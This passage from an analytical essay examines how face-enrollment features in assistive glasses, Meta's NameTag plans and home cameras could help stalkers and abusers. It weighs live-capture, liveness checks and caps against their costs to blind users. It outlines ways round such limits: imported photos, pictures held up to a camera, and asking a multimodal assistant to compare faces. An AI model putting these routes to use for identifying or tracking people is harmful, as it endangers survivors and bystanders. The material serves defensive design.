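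Such tools are common in app stores. Almansoori, Gallardo and colleagues (2022) searched Google Play for them in *A Global Survey of Android Dual-Use Applications Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance*. They found 3,988 dual-use apps among 51,868, according to *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025), a comparison of parental control apps. The 2025 paper also describes an earlier study in which Chatterjee and colleagues found that several apps advertised for monitoring children also promoted spying on intimate partners.

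Familiar-face recognition fits the dual-use description well, and enrolling a face to stalk someone takes no more skill than enrolling a friend's. The UI-bound adversary that Freed and colleagues describe usually works on the victim's own phone or account, so she can sometimes lock him out or buy a new phone. She has no settings to change when someone abuses face enrollment, because he does it on his own device.

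Freed and colleagues recommend that designers review products for partner abuse and make them harder for abusers to use while keeping them easy for everyone else, such as by removing functions that mainly interest abusers. That advice is difficult to apply to face enrollment because a blind user and a stalker want the same function. Designers have to make it harder for stalkers through the details around it, such as which pictures the app accepts.

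Demand for Refuge's help with technology abuse is growing. Its specialist team received 512 referrals in 2024 and 829 in 2025, a rise of 62%. NO MORE's *Lessons from the Frontline* reports that referrals rose 78% from the 2024/25 financial year to 2025/26. The Independent reported that Refuge attributed the rise to the growing accessibility and reach of wearable technology. The totals can't confirm that explanation, because they cover every kind of technology and the team also handles economic abuse. Refuge's examples of rising abuse include stalkerware, deepfakes and control over online banking. More referrals could also mean that more survivors and police officers know the team exists.

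The abuse through wearables that Refuge describes involves functions other than face recognition. Its staff have seen abusers use glasses to record survivors secretly, and watches or rings to track their location or health data. Mina's abuser first found her through cloud accounts linked to a smartwatch she had left behind. Emma Pickering, who heads the team, told The Independent that an instant identification feature could let abusers locate and track survivors, but she was speaking about Meta's plans and described no case of this happening.

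A brief news search found no documented case of someone using an enrolled gallery to stalk or monitor another person, only cases of covert filming, such as the one investigated in South Korea. Face recognition is also missing from the 27 types of attack that Freed and colleagues list and the 39 instances of abuse that Stephenson and colleagues summarize. Neither group of researchers asked about galleries specifically, and Freed and colleagues published in 2018, when fewer people owned camera glasses.

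The lack of known cases is weak evidence that the abuse is rare. Most participants in the study by Stephenson and colleagues described a case where the victim was sure of the abuse but could not prove it from the device, even though the device was in her own home. A woman whose former partner uses an app that recognizes her face and speaks her name through his earpiece would notice only that he keeps turning up. She would probably suspect her phone, and a technician who found nothing on it could not explain how he recognizes her.

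Still, abusers have had little reason to use a face gallery. A location app on the target's phone works at any distance, and a hidden tracker is cheap and doesn't require the abuser to be nearby. Fourteen of Stephenson and colleagues' 20 participants discussed hidden trackers. Enrollment would appeal mainly to an abuser who has lost those options because the target has replaced her phone and searched her car, but can still predict some of the places she has to go.

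## Where the enrolled faces come from

The instructions for Envision, Seeing AI and OrCam all have the user photograph someone who is present. Other products collect pictures in other ways, and some need nothing from the person they enroll. The source matters for misuse because different kinds of abusers can get different pictures of a target. The table orders five sources by how much the enrolled person has to do.

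| Source of the pictures | The enrolled person's part | Example | Abuser it serves most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posing for the user's camera | Faces the camera for some seconds | OrCam MyEye | Former partner who enrolled her during the relationship |
| The user's photo library | Appeared in a picture at some time | Apple's Home app | Former partner who has only old photos |
| Contacts on a social network | Is connected to the user and has photos there | Accessibility Bot | An abuser who is still connected to her or her friends |
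| Anyone with a public account | Keeps a public account | An option for Meta's NameTag | Stranger |
| Every face the camera has seen | Walks past | Wyze and Blink home cameras | Household member |

Someone who poses at least knows about the camera, so most strangers can't be enrolled this way. But a man can still enroll his partner while they are together, and posing gives him the best pictures. A blind husband can also easily enroll his wife's friends if they are happy to pose. The table is therefore not ordered by danger.

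When an app lets users enroll faces from their photo library, they can use any picture they have saved. A former partner can enroll a woman from holiday pictures, or send them to a helper who does the same. A stranger can save her profile pictures and enroll her from those. Importing photos is just as useful to a blind man meeting his nieces at the airport, or to a woman whose tremor keeps her from taking sharp pictures.

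When the enrolled faces come from social network contacts, as in Accessibility Bot, the user doesn't have to collect any pictures. A target can end the connection, which she can't do with a private gallery, but this helps her only if the system then deletes her template from the user's phone. A household member is often already connected to his partner's friends, so he would get most of his gallery without effort.

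If the source is every public account, the company, not the user, chooses whom to enroll. The device can then tell him names he didn't know, which makes it a face search among one company's members. A stranger could look at a woman on a train and learn which account is hers. A former partner who catches sight of a survivor living under a new name could learn that name. Either woman could make her account private, but a hairdresser who finds customers on Instagram, for example, would lose business by doing so.

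A camera that stores every face it captures lets the user decide later whom to name. A man who noticed a woman on Monday could label her picture on Tuesday, without knowing who she is, and get an alert the next time she passes. But this might also be the easiest method for the blind teacher with 140 pupils, who could name them after the first week of school without photographing each one.

### Two versions of NameTag

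Meta has considered at least two of these sources for its camera glasses. In February 2026, MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* summarized a New York Times report based on an internal document and people involved in the plans. The feature would let wearers identify people and get information about them through Meta's AI assistant. One version would recognize people the user knows through a Meta platform. The other would also identify people the user may not know who have a public account on a Meta site such as Instagram. Neither version would have let users identify everyone they met.

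The scope of the version for known people would depend on what counts as knowing someone. Facebook friends have both agreed to the connection, but anyone can follow a public Instagram account without approval. If following were enough, a stranger could add a woman to his gallery by tapping a button on her profile. The reported plans don't specify whether it would be.

Meta had once planned to introduce the feature at a conference for the blind. In February it told the Times that it was "still thinking through options" and would take a thoughtful approach before any release.

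### The code in the Meta AI app

On June 4, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* reported that much of NameTag was already on customers' phones. As early as January, Meta had added the core components to Meta AI, the companion app for its Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses. People had downloaded the app more than 50 million times. Far fewer could have used the feature, because it needs the glasses, and their manufacturer sold a little over seven million pairs in 2025, according to MacRumors.

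The app contained three models, which detected faces, cropped them and computed templates. It would compare each new template with those stored on the phone and notify the wearer of any match. If a face matched no one, the app would crop it, index it and save it in a folder marked "pending".

The Threat Lab at EFF, a digital rights group, used static analysis (reading a program's code without running it) to confirm that the code was there. EFF reported that each template consisted of 2,048 numbers. These numbers aren't measurements of the face and don't rule out a false match, so EFF went too far in describing them as uniquely representing the positions of a person's facial features.

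The size of the templates hints that the system was meant for a user's contacts rather than for public accounts, because a database of contacts fits more easily on a phone. If each of a template's 2,048 numbers takes up four bytes, the template needs about 8 kilobytes. A thousand contacts would then need about 8 megabytes, no more than a few ordinary photos. A hundred million public accounts would need about 820 gigabytes, more than most phones can hold. The public-account version was still possible, since Meta could shorten the templates or send each phone only a selection.

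According to EFF, one researcher tested the code by manually adding a face to the app's database from a computer connected to the phone, and the glasses detected that face when it came into view. The system could therefore run from camera to match, although ordinary users could not switch it on. A single informal trial does not show how often the system would have made mistakes.

The May version of the app relabeled the feature "Connections" and invited users to "remember the people you met." That wording could refer to Facebook friends, or to people the glasses had seen and the user had later named. WIRED could not determine whose faces the database would include, how the app would create their profiles or how many people it could identify.

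The "pending" folder matters most for bystanders because it would have held pictures and templates of people with no connection to the wearer. Its purpose is unknown. The app might have prompted the wearer to name the faces later, as home cameras do. WIRED found that the database was set up to receive updates from Meta, so the app might instead have checked the faces again whenever new templates arrived. In either case, the glasses could have recognized someone the wearer had only passed in the street.

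Meta had also tried out another company's software. WIRED's *Meta Tapped a Pentagon Supplier to Prototype Face Recognition for Its Glasses* described a license from Rank One Computing, a Denver company that earns about 80% of its revenue from government clients. The license, tied to a test version of the Meta AI app, covers face recognition and liveness detection and allows up to 10 million templates, far more than one user's friends would require. That limit is weak evidence that Meta wanted a gallery of millions, because it is only a maximum and may be a standard size for large customers. Meta declined to explain the arrangement.

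### The removal and Meta's answers

Meta published a new version of the app on June 5, one day after the first report. WIRED examined it and reported that the recognition software was gone, along with the "Person recognized" alert and the folder for unidentified faces. A few fragments remained, including a dead link that would have opened a recognized person's profile. It isn't clear whether that meant a Facebook or Instagram profile or an entry in the app.

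Meta's public answers were harder to reconcile with the code. Andy Stone, its vice president of communications, wrote that Meta couldn't answer questions about how the system would work because "the feature does not exist." That was true only in the sense that customers couldn't use it. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, called the reporting "incredibly misleading". Horne (2026), in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*, quotes a more measured response from spokesperson Ryan Daniels, who called the findings "merely evidence" that Meta was exploring such features. Meta also said it was "not building a central face database."

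Meta did not explain the removal. The headline of The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* says Meta denied that the timing was related to WIRED's story, but the article reports only that Meta didn't answer. The company also declined to say whether it had already created the face database, how long the app would keep unrecognized people's faces, or whether those faces would ever be sent back to its servers. EFF raised two more unanswered questions: whether NameTag would return and what Meta had done with any data from internal testing. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, was one of more than 70 organizations that had demanded in April that Meta scrap the feature.

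In September, two families from Illinois and California sued Meta. Biometric Update's *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses* describes their claim that Meta computed templates from photos on Facebook and Instagram so that NameTag could identify the people in them. They cite a Meta patent application, published in May, for glasses that compare a captured face with templates made from profile photos, tagged photos or videos that a platform already holds. PYMNTS's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Smart Glasses Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that they also cite accounts of Meta employees saying NameTag could recognize a user's connections or people with public Instagram accounts. This evidence suggests that Meta considered using those photos, but companies patent many things they never build, and the evidence doesn't show that Meta used them.

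Meta called the suit meritless and said it was "not building a universal face database", according to the statement quoted in PetaPixel's *Meta Hit With Class-Action Lawsuit For Allegedly Using Instagram Photos* (2026). In June, it had said "central" instead of "universal". Neither word rules out a smaller collection for each user, with templates of that user's contacts sent to their phone.

By November the wording had changed again. *Meta智能眼鏡及Meta AI安全保障機制 防偷拍及保護私隱措施*, a summary of Meta's safety material in the Hong Kong newspaper am730, reports that the company neither offers nor is developing a function that identifies strangers through its glasses. If "strangers" means people the wearer doesn't know, Meta has given up the public-account version, at least for now. The version for contacts and a gallery of people the wearer has met are both still possible. As of December, Meta had launched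 neither, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric features in smart glasses could trigger AI Act rules*.

Three of the four abusers could still use a gallery made up of their contacts. Both kinds of former partner could use it to recognize the target for as long as she stayed connected to them, and a household member could use it to recognize his partner's friends. The restriction would mainly stop the stranger, and only if connecting required the target's agreement.

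### Home cameras that collect faces first

Home cameras that Apple, Wyze and Amazon sell or support already use two of these sources to fill a gallery of faces without anyone having to pose.

Apple's Home app can take names from the owner's photo library. Apple's *iPod touch User Guide*, written for iOS 15 and now several years old, says that the app notifies the owner when someone tagged in the Photos app comes to the door. The owner can also name recent visitors from the camera's pictures. The app can ignore the photo library, use it only for the owner's own notifications, or use it for everyone in the home. With the last setting, if a woman has tagged her friends in her own photos, her partner also gets alerts naming them when they come to the door, without having enrolled anyone himself.

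Wyze cameras enroll faces only from their own recordings. According to Wyze's *How do I train Friendly Faces?*, the camera picks out faces in its videos and labels each new one "Someone" until the owner names it. It keeps collecting new faces as long as people appear. The owner can also search the last 14 days for recordings that contain faces.

*AI Feature*, a help page for Blink, one of Amazon's camera brands, gives the most detail. Blink's Known Faces function is off by default. Once the owner turns it on, the software adds every clearly visible face to a cloud library as an unnamed profile, which the owner can name. Alerts then read "Chris at Front Door" instead of "Person at Front Door". The owner can switch alerts on or off for each person and filter old clips by who appears in them. Ring, Amazon's better-known camera brand, also lets owners name faces that a camera has recorded.

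If a suspicious household member enrolls a friend of his partner's by taking her picture, he learns about her visits only from that day on. A camera that has been collecting faces all along also lets him review earlier visits. If he starts to suspect someone on Friday, he can go through that person's visits from the past two weeks.

Blink deletes an unnamed profile if the camera doesn't see the person again within 30 days, and any profile after 180 days without a match. This protects a courier who comes once but does little for a friend who visits every week, because each visit restarts the countdown, and regular visitors are the people a controlling partner most wants to know about.

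Blink recommends telling people before saving them as Known Faces and warns owners that some laws require explicit consent. But the software may already have made a profile of the visitor by then, because it can do so before the owner chooses a name. Because of local laws, Blink doesn't offer the function in Illinois, Texas, Portland or Quebec.

A home camera is fixed in place, and Blink's recognition works best between half a meter and three meters, so it mostly captures people who come to the door. If glasses collected faces in the same way, the gallery would include people from every shop, train and waiting room the wearer had visited. A stalker who encountered someone by chance would then have that person's face stored and could add a name to it at any time.

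### Asking an assistant to compare two pictures

A user may not need to build a gallery. In principle, a user can give a multimodal assistant, such as Google's Gemini, an old photo of someone and a new picture from the camera, and ask whether both show the same person. The old photo then serves as a gallery of one, even though no menu item is labeled as enrollment.

Face recognition systems like those in OrCam and Envision compare two cropped faces, whereas a multimodal assistant uses the whole scene. A typical multimodal model cuts each picture into small patches, turns every patch into a list of numbers, and processes these lists together with the words of the question to write an answer. Hair, clothing and background can therefore all affect its reply. This may help a blind man who knows that his sister is wearing a red coat, but it can also produce a confident "yes" based on the coat.

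The assistant also has no match threshold that its provider could raise to reduce false matches. The provider can only change the model or its instructions and test again. This method may therefore put a woman who resembles the target in more danger than a proper gallery would, particularly if the person asking has never met the target.

That person also gains most from the method. A helper sent out with a photo by a former partner, or a stranger with pictures from social media, may see a woman who could be the target and want to be sure. The method is less suited to waiting for someone, because the user has to ask about each picture, and an app that asked automatically would add cost and delay every time. OrCam's automatic mode needs no such questions.

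A rule against naming people from their faces might not stop this, because the user supplies the identity and asks only for a comparison. If providers also made their assistants refuse such comparisons, the blind man at the airport could not ask which of the people coming out is his sister, and a blind woman could not ask whether two family photos show the same aunt.

Another approach is to hide faces from the assistant, as Google does on its new glasses, which were due in stores on December 10. Biometric Update's *Google’s AI glasses raise questions about enforcing biometric privacy protections* reports that the paired phone automatically obscures bystanders' faces before images reach Gemini. Google's policies also prohibit apps on the glasses from using face recognition or identifying bystanders in real time.

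Obscuring faces protects the target better than a refusal does, because a user can't talk the assistant into comparing faces it never received. But it also prevents everyone else from using the assistant to recognize people, including a blind survivor who wants to know whether the man at the bus stop is her former husband.

The protection covers only pictures sent from the glasses to Gemini. Faces remain in ordinary photos and videos, so a user could give one to a different assistant. Other companies' apps can use the camera with the wearer's permission, and Google's documentation doesn't describe any operating system control that would stop them from analyzing faces. Google may still be able to act against apps that break its rules, but it is unclear how it would do so for apps from outside its store.

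Meta makes a similar promise about its glasses, but the evidence is against it. Meta told a court in Amsterdam on November 26 that the glasses' software makes faces unrecognizable before images leave the user's devices. In December, the Dutch consumer association Consumentenbond reported that images with clearly recognizable faces had reached Meta's servers when wearers asked the AI assistant a question, according to Biometric Update. Meta disputes that it processes data unlawfully, and the court expected to rule by December 24. If Consumentenbond is right, the blurring can't be relied on to prevent face comparisons.

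### Models personalized from a few pictures

Developers can also adapt a multimodal model to recognize a particular person, so that the user doesn't have to supply the old photo each time. One way is to give the model a new word, such as "Anna", and find a list of numbers to represent it so that the model uses the word correctly. The rest of the model is unchanged.

Suppose that v is the list of numbers for the new word. The training material consists of a few pictures of Anna and some of other people, each with a question such as "Is Anna in this picture?" and the right answer. Training looks for the v that makes this sum as small as possible:

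L(v) = −Σ log P(right answer | picture, question, v)

P is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. A picture adds nothing to the sum if P is 1, because the logarithm is then 0, and about 2.3 if P is 0.1. Training changes v step by step until the model tends to answer "yes" for Anna and "no" for everyone else. The pictures of other people are needed because, without them, a v that made the model answer "yes" to every face would do equally well.

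The finished vector v serves much the same purpose as a face template, but it may also encode the person's usual hairstyle or the room in the photos, so it may recognize her less reliably if she has since moved away and cut her hair. Developers can also adjust a small part of the model, or store the photos with a name and automatically add them to every question sent to the model. Any of these methods can work from old photos, and the person in them doesn't have to do anything.

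A limit built into a "Teach a Face" menu has no effect on this kind of enrollment, since the user never opens the menu. A provider that offers personalization could check the training pictures for faces and refuse them, but nobody can refuse them when a person adapts a freely available model on their own computer. Adapting a model takes programming skill, though, and the partner abuse that Freed and colleagues documented mostly involved the menus of ordinary apps. The risk would grow if someone turned the method into an app that needs only a name and a few photos.

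## Allowing enrollment only from a live camera

A maker can keep holiday photos and social media pictures out of a gallery by blocking imports. Live-capture enrollment accepts only pictures that the device's own camera takes at that moment. People often assume that it also guarantees that the enrolled person was there and agreed, but those are separate requirements:

- Live capture means that this device takes the picture now.
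- A real face means that the camera sees a person and not a picture of one.
- Cooperation means that the person knowingly takes part, for instance by turning their head on request or speaking a phrase.

Requiring a live camera for enrollment does not ensure that the person being enrolled is present. If a former partner points his phone at a framed holiday photo, an app that only blocks imported images will accept the picture.

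Checking that a face is real doesn't show that the person is cooperating, either. A user can photograph a woman reading at the next café table, and she may never notice. Home cameras that collect faces automatically, such as Blink's, meet both the live-capture and real-face requirements every time someone comes to the door, even though a visitor who rings the bell hasn't agreed to be enrolled.

Envision's instructions call for pictures from different angles, but these don't show that the person cooperated, because people turn their heads without being asked. A correct response to a request that the device picks at random, such as "look left, then up", is much better evidence, because a passerby is unlikely to make the right movement at the right moment.

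Even a correct response doesn't prove free consent. A woman may turn her head because her husband gets angry when she refuses him. Another may pose happily because she thinks the glasses will only help the wearer greet her. In *Pedestrian Detection with Wearable Cameras for the Blind*, Lee, Sato and colleagues (2020) showed people online a video of a blind person walking past with a camera, then one of what the camera reported about passersby. Sighted participants became more reserved about the technology after learning what information it extracted. Someone who posed for five pictures might likewise change her mind when she learns what the device can do with them.

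### How a liveness check works

Liveness checks test for a real face. CITeR (2025), a research center for identification technology, lists three categories from the international standard. In a passive check, the person does nothing while software examines the picture for signs of a copy, such as the dots of a print or the glare of a screen. A second kind looks for an involuntary response, such as a change in the pupils. The third kind requires a voluntary response, such as blinking at a given moment or saying a few randomly chosen words. Testers often call checks that require the person to act "active", although the standard doesn't define the term.

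Only a voluntary response is evidence that the person being enrolled is cooperating, since a passive check can succeed with someone who doesn't know a camera is pointing at her. The requests for a response would have to be spoken, because when a blind user photographs a friend with a phone's back camera, the user can't see the screen and it faces away from the friend.

A typical check gives each picture a score for how likely it is to be a fake, and the device refuses pictures that score above a threshold. Two error rates describe how well this works:

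share of fakes accepted = fakes that pass ÷ all fakes tested

share of real faces refused = real faces that fail ÷ all real faces tested

A stricter threshold accepts fewer fakes but rejects more real faces. As with the match threshold, only a better check or better pictures can reduce both errors.

### What the tests found

Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested 82 passive programs for detecting fake faces, from 45 developers, in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, a report for NIST, the US standards institute. They used about 20,000 pictures of fakes and 21,000 of real faces. When set to refuse 1% of real faces, the best four programs accepted almost no printed photos or screens. In a harder version of that test, every program made more errors, though the best still accepted only 0.5% of the fakes.

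Some of the other fakes, which NIST didn't identify, were much harder to detect. The best program accepted 13% of one type. To accept only 1% of that type, even the program that did best at that setting would have had to refuse 20% of real faces.

The result for prints and screens matters most here, because an abuser with only photos is likely to use those. But the evaluation is three years old and left out active checks, special hardware, and images fed to an app electronically instead of shown to the camera. A maker therefore needs a way to confirm that the picture came from the camera, as well as a good liveness check.

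Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reported the newest results in March 2026, from a test for the US Department of Homeland Security. Eight of the 12 passive systems refused few enough real faces to meet the minimum standard, but only one accepted few enough fakes to meet the standard for those. That system, from Paravision, refused less than 0.5% of real faces and accepted 1.7% of fakes. Of the six active systems, one from Idemia refused 4.8% of real faces and accepted 3.3% of fakes, and another refused 6% but accepted no fakes. The article doesn't separate the results by type of fake, so it doesn't show how often these systems would accept an ordinary photo on a screen.

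Lighting can matter as much as the choice of system. For *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) photographed 634 volunteers with three phone models and ran the pictures through nine commercial passive systems. The vendors had aimed to refuse 1% of real faces. With staff guiding the volunteers in office lighting, the systems refused 4% on average. The average was 8% when volunteers used an automatic capture app on their own, and 14% in low light.

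A few poor systems pulled those averages up. The medians were 0%, 2% and 4%, and the researchers' statistical model predicts 1.4%, 2.8% and 5.4% for a typical system. In low light, one system refused 66% of real faces on an iPhone 14 but 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22. Only one of the nine systems stayed below 3% on every phone in all three conditions. The researchers tested no fakes, however, so a system that rarely refused real faces might also accept fake ones.

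These tests probably underestimate how often a check would refuse pictures that a blind user takes of a friend. NIST's pictures each showed a single cooperative person, roughly centered. Howard and colleagues' volunteers had either a staff member or on-screen instructions to help them face the camera.

### A worked example with 1,000 honest enrollments

Suppose that a check refuses 5% of real faces. In 1,000 honest enrollments, it will refuse 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 people.

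If the people who were refused could try again with the same 5% risk, only two or three of the 1,000 would fail twice. In practice, more would, because the dim kitchen or particular phone that caused the first refusal will often cause the second. Checking more pictures also raises the risk of a refusal. If an app took five pictures and checked each one separately, the chance that all five would pass would be 0.95⁵, or about 77%, assuming that the refusals are independent. About 226 of the 1,000 enrollments would then have at least one refusal.

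The table converts the test results to the same scale.

| System and conditions | Real faces refused per 1,000 | Fakes accepted per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 50 | Not specified |
| Average of nine passive systems, office light | 40 | Not tested |
| Average of nine passive systems, automatic capture | 80 | Not tested |
| Average of nine passive systems, low light | 140 | Not tested |
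| Paravision, passive | Fewer than 5 | 17 |
| Idemia, active | 48 | 33 |
| Unnamed active system | 60 | 0 |

How many honest people a check refuses for each fake it stops depends on how common fakes are:

honest refusals per fake stopped = ((1 − q) × r) ÷ (q × (1 − a))

In this formula, q is the share of enrollment attempts that use a fake, r is the share of real faces refused, and a is the share of fakes accepted. Nobody has published a figure for q. If it were 1 in 1,000, a check with Idemia's rates would refuse about 50 honest people for each fake it stopped, and one with Paravision's rates would refuse about five. The check could still be worthwhile, since a refusal usually delays a user by a minute and an accepted fake could help a stalker find someone. The formula also leaves out abusers who never try because they know about the check.

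An abuser can also try again after a refusal. If each attempt with a fake had an independent 3.3% chance of passing, an abuser who tried ten times would have about a 29% chance of getting through. A maker could lock enrollment after several failures, but this would also shut out blind users whose attempts fail because of poor light or a shaky hand.

### Which abusers it stops

Live capture with a reliable liveness check works best against abusers who have only pictures of the target. A former partner who bought the device after the separation can't enroll her from his holiday photos, a stranger can't enroll her from her profile pictures, and a helper sent by a former partner can't enroll her from a photo he was given. Each would first have to get her in front of his camera, so the device can't help him find her the first time.

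Live-camera enrollment protects less well when a stalker already knows one place where his target will be. A former partner who sees her when he collects the children could photograph her then and use the face template to recognize her elsewhere, and a stranger could do the same at her gym. Requiring her cooperation, such as looking left and then up, would stop both men unless they could trick or frighten her into responding. Being asked to do this by a stranger would also give her a reason to remember him.

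These requirements don't stop a former partner who enrolled the target during the relationship, because he could meet all three while they were together. A manufacturer could set templates to expire after a year and require a new live enrollment. But he might still have hers for months after she left, and every blind user would have to re-enroll their friends and family each year.

Requiring a live camera does little to stop a blind household member from enrolling visitors either, because they will usually pose if he asks. Requiring the visitor's cooperation would at least stop a sighted man from enrolling someone unnoticed over dinner. But he could get the same result from a home camera that collects faces at the door, unless its maker also had to ask each visitor to take part.

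### What it costs blind users

Live capture requires someone to aim a camera at a face, which is difficult without sight. The best measurements come from Lee and colleagues' corridor test with camera glasses. The head was in about 98% of the pictures when the passerby was more than six feet away, but in 56% on average within six feet. OrCam tells users to enroll a person from about one meter away, a distance at which the glasses in this test often missed the head.

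Conversation made aiming the camera harder. While talking to the passerby, eight of the ten participants missed the passerby or their head in more than a quarter of their pictures. The share was higher, up to 91%, for three participants who had been blind from birth and had never used a wearable camera. Video from a fixed camera showed that they were standing next to the passerby but not facing them. They were asking for an office number, not trying to take a portrait, so they would probably do better during a deliberate enrollment.

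The evidence on phones comes mainly from blind people photographing objects. Of the 12 blind participants in *Blind Users Accessing Their Training Images in Teachable Object Recognizers* (2022), nine reported trouble with framing and two each with focus, lighting and holding the camera steady. Nine participants in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024) also found framing difficult, so the problem persisted. A friend's face is easier to photograph in one respect, because the friend can tell the user where to point the camera.

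*Essential, Yet Overlooked* (Oommen and Sharma, 2026) shows what can happen when a strict photo check has no accessible alternative. It draws on interviews with 16 blind and low-vision people about proving their identity to US government services. One participant lost access to her benefit letters after repeatedly failing to upload a usable photo of her ID. Another used his elbow to judge the height when photographing his card, then ran the picture through text recognition to check that he had the correct side. The study found that people who can't use the official route tend to adopt less secure workarounds instead of giving up. A blind user who can't complete a live enrollment might likewise hand the phone to an acquaintance or turn to an app with no checks.

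The friend being enrolled usually has to pass the liveness check, and that friend may well be sighted. But blind people also have blind friends and spouses, who find some checks hard. On April 30, 2025, India's Supreme Court ruled on identity checks at banks and phone companies that required customers to blink or read a code on a screen. Simte (2025), in *Access Denied?*, reports that the court found such checks violated the rights of blind people and of acid attack survivors with facial injuries. The court told the central bank to ensure that other ways of proving liveness are accepted, according to Verdictum's *Supreme Court Issues Directions For Making Process Of Digital KYC Accessible*. A device that accepted only a blink could not enroll some of the people its users most want to recognize.

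The four legitimate users described earlier would each lose something different:

- The man waiting for his nieces at the airport couldn't enroll them until they had already found him.
- The teacher could enroll her pupils in class, but the time adds up. At the 23 seconds that people needed on average for Idemia's active check, 140 pupils would take about 54 minutes, even without a single refusal.
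- The woman with a tremor could no longer use pictures that other people had taken, so she would need a helper for every new friend.
- The survivor could not enroll her former partner without approaching the man she wants to avoid.

A better liveness check makes things worse for a survivor who wants to enroll her abuser from a photo. Her photo and a stalker's photo of his target are both technically fakes, so a check that blocks one also blocks the other.

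### Spoken help with framing

Aiming is the easiest of these problems to reduce. *Generative UI as an Accessibility Bridge* (2026) describes an app for blind people who photograph things they want to sell. Ten times a second, it checks where the object is and gives its position by sound on a three-by-three grid. In a test with four blind or low-vision people, pictures taken with the app were off-center by an average of 46 pixels, compared with 123 for Seeing AI and 127 for the iPad's own camera. One participant no longer needed her parents to check her photos. Four people are too few for a firm estimate. Software can locate faces at least as easily as most objects, so similar guidance could help blind users aim at a face.

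A device can also record a short video and keep the usable pictures, so the user doesn't have to get each shot right. In the corridor test, the head was in view in an average of 56% of pictures. At that rate, a 20-second session with one picture a second would produce about 11 pictures with the head in view. Someone who missed the head 91% of the time would still get about two. Video can also help with liveness checks, as some of the programs that Ngan and colleagues tested made fewer errors with video than with single pictures.

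Spoken guidance doesn't allow enrollment from photos, because the app still needs a real face. But it makes secret enrollment easier, since a sighted man could follow the directions through an earphone without looking at the woman he was enrolling. The maker could have the app play the directions through a loudspeaker, so everyone nearby would hear that an enrollment was under way. Blind users would lose some privacy, but in an honest enrollment the friend being enrolled already knows what is happening.

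### Letting relatives capture their own faces

The maker could let relatives abroad enroll from their own phones. For example, the user sends his sister a link, and she opens it on her phone. The app takes new pictures of her face, runs a liveness check and asks her to turn her head. It then sends a template to the user's glasses. The user's own device no longer has to take the picture, but enrollment still requires a real face and the person's cooperation.

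A sighted relative can frame her own face more easily than a blind user can frame it for her. The check may still reject her, though. Howard and colleagues' systems rejected an average of 8% of real faces when volunteers used the capture app without help. The link would also suit the woman with a tremor, because her friends could enroll themselves without a helper.

A sighted person could also guide the user's camera remotely. In *From the Lab to People's Home* (2022), a sighted experimenter watched through the smart glasses of blind participants at home and had to give aiming directions only six times in the entire study. The participants were photographing objects, not faces. A remote helper solves the aiming problem, but the helper also sees who is in the room, and users still can't enroll relatives abroad because the person being enrolled has to be there.

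Self-capture brings back some of the risk that live capture removes, because the maker has to trust a phone it knows little about. An abuser could open the link himself and present a picture of the target, and only the liveness check and the app's ability to reject images that didn't come from a camera would stop him. NIST excluded such images from its evaluation but noted that software on personal devices can't easily distinguish a virtual camera from a real one. Self-capture also makes coercion easier, since a controlling partner can remotely pressure someone into completing a link. If the link goes to an address or account that the target controls, she at least learns that someone wants to enroll her.

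### Reviewed exceptions

Neither remedy helps the survivor, because her former partner won't pose or open a link, and he shouldn't know that she wants to enroll him. She would need an exception that lets her enroll him from an old photo after someone reviews her case. The maker's staff could review it, or a domestic abuse charity could vouch for her.

A reviewer would have to judge the applicant's account, and an abuser can give the same account with the roles reversed. Requiring a protection order would make lying harder, but many survivors don't have one. The reviewer would also collect frightened people's names, photos and circumstances, which would put them in danger if someone misused the file. A charity that already knows the survivor could confirm her account without passing those details to the maker, but this would help only survivors who have contacted a charity.

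Exceptions that depend on goodwill can also be slow and uneven. One of the Indian cases concerned an acid attack survivor who couldn't open an account at ICICI Bank because she couldn't blink for the camera. According to her petition, as reported in Moneylife's *Supreme Court Issues 20 Directions to Ease KYC for Visually Impaired*, the bank made an exception only after an uproar on social media. A blind woman hiding from a former partner can't seek that kind of publicity, so a maker that offers exceptions would have to publish how to request one and how quickly it will answer.

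## Limiting how many faces can be enrolled

Live-camera enrollment restricts which pictures a user can enroll, but not how many people. Makers can limit the number in four ways. An enrollment cap sets how many people the gallery can hold at one time. A rate limit sets how many the user can add in a day or a week. A replacement limit controls how often the user can delete one person to make room for another, and an expiry date removes people after a set time. A cap alone doesn't limit how many people the user can enroll over time. If a gallery holds 50 people and the user replaces one of them with someone new every day, 415 people will have been in it by the end of a year.

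### The caps in current products

Ring allows up to 50 profiles, according to its help page *Familiar Faces*. Blink has the same limit, which covers named and unnamed faces combined. Ring's probably does too, since it applies to a library with one tab for named faces and another for unnamed ones.

OrCam gives the limit of 100 people mentioned earlier, but Haider's *OrCam MyEye*, a 2021 product review by an eye doctor, gives a limit of 150 for the MyEye Pro, or 75 if the user teaches the device each person with and without a face mask. The limits of 100 and 150 may apply to different versions.

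Of these makers, only Ring has given a reason for its number, and that reason is convenience. According to T3's *Ring’s Familiar Faces feature arrives in the UK*, the company calls 50 the "sweet spot" that should cover most households without becoming overwhelming. Amazon's *Introducing Familiar Faces* gives examples of the people users might enroll, from family and neighbors to a babysitter or dog walker. OrCam's and Blink's help pages give no reason, but Haider's figure of 75 suggests one for OrCam. If OrCam wanted to limit how many people a user could watch, it wouldn't need to count a second set of pictures of the same person toward the cap. The cap more likely reflects memory, processing time or accuracy.

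### How false matches grow with the gallery

Accuracy is a plausible reason because every enrolled face gives the device another chance to mistake a stranger for someone. Let f be the false match rate for one comparison. The chance that the comparison causes no false match is 1 − f. With N enrolled faces, a stranger avoids a false match only if all N comparisons go right, and the chance of that is (1 − f)^N. Therefore

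chance of a false match for one stranger = 1 − (1 − f)^N

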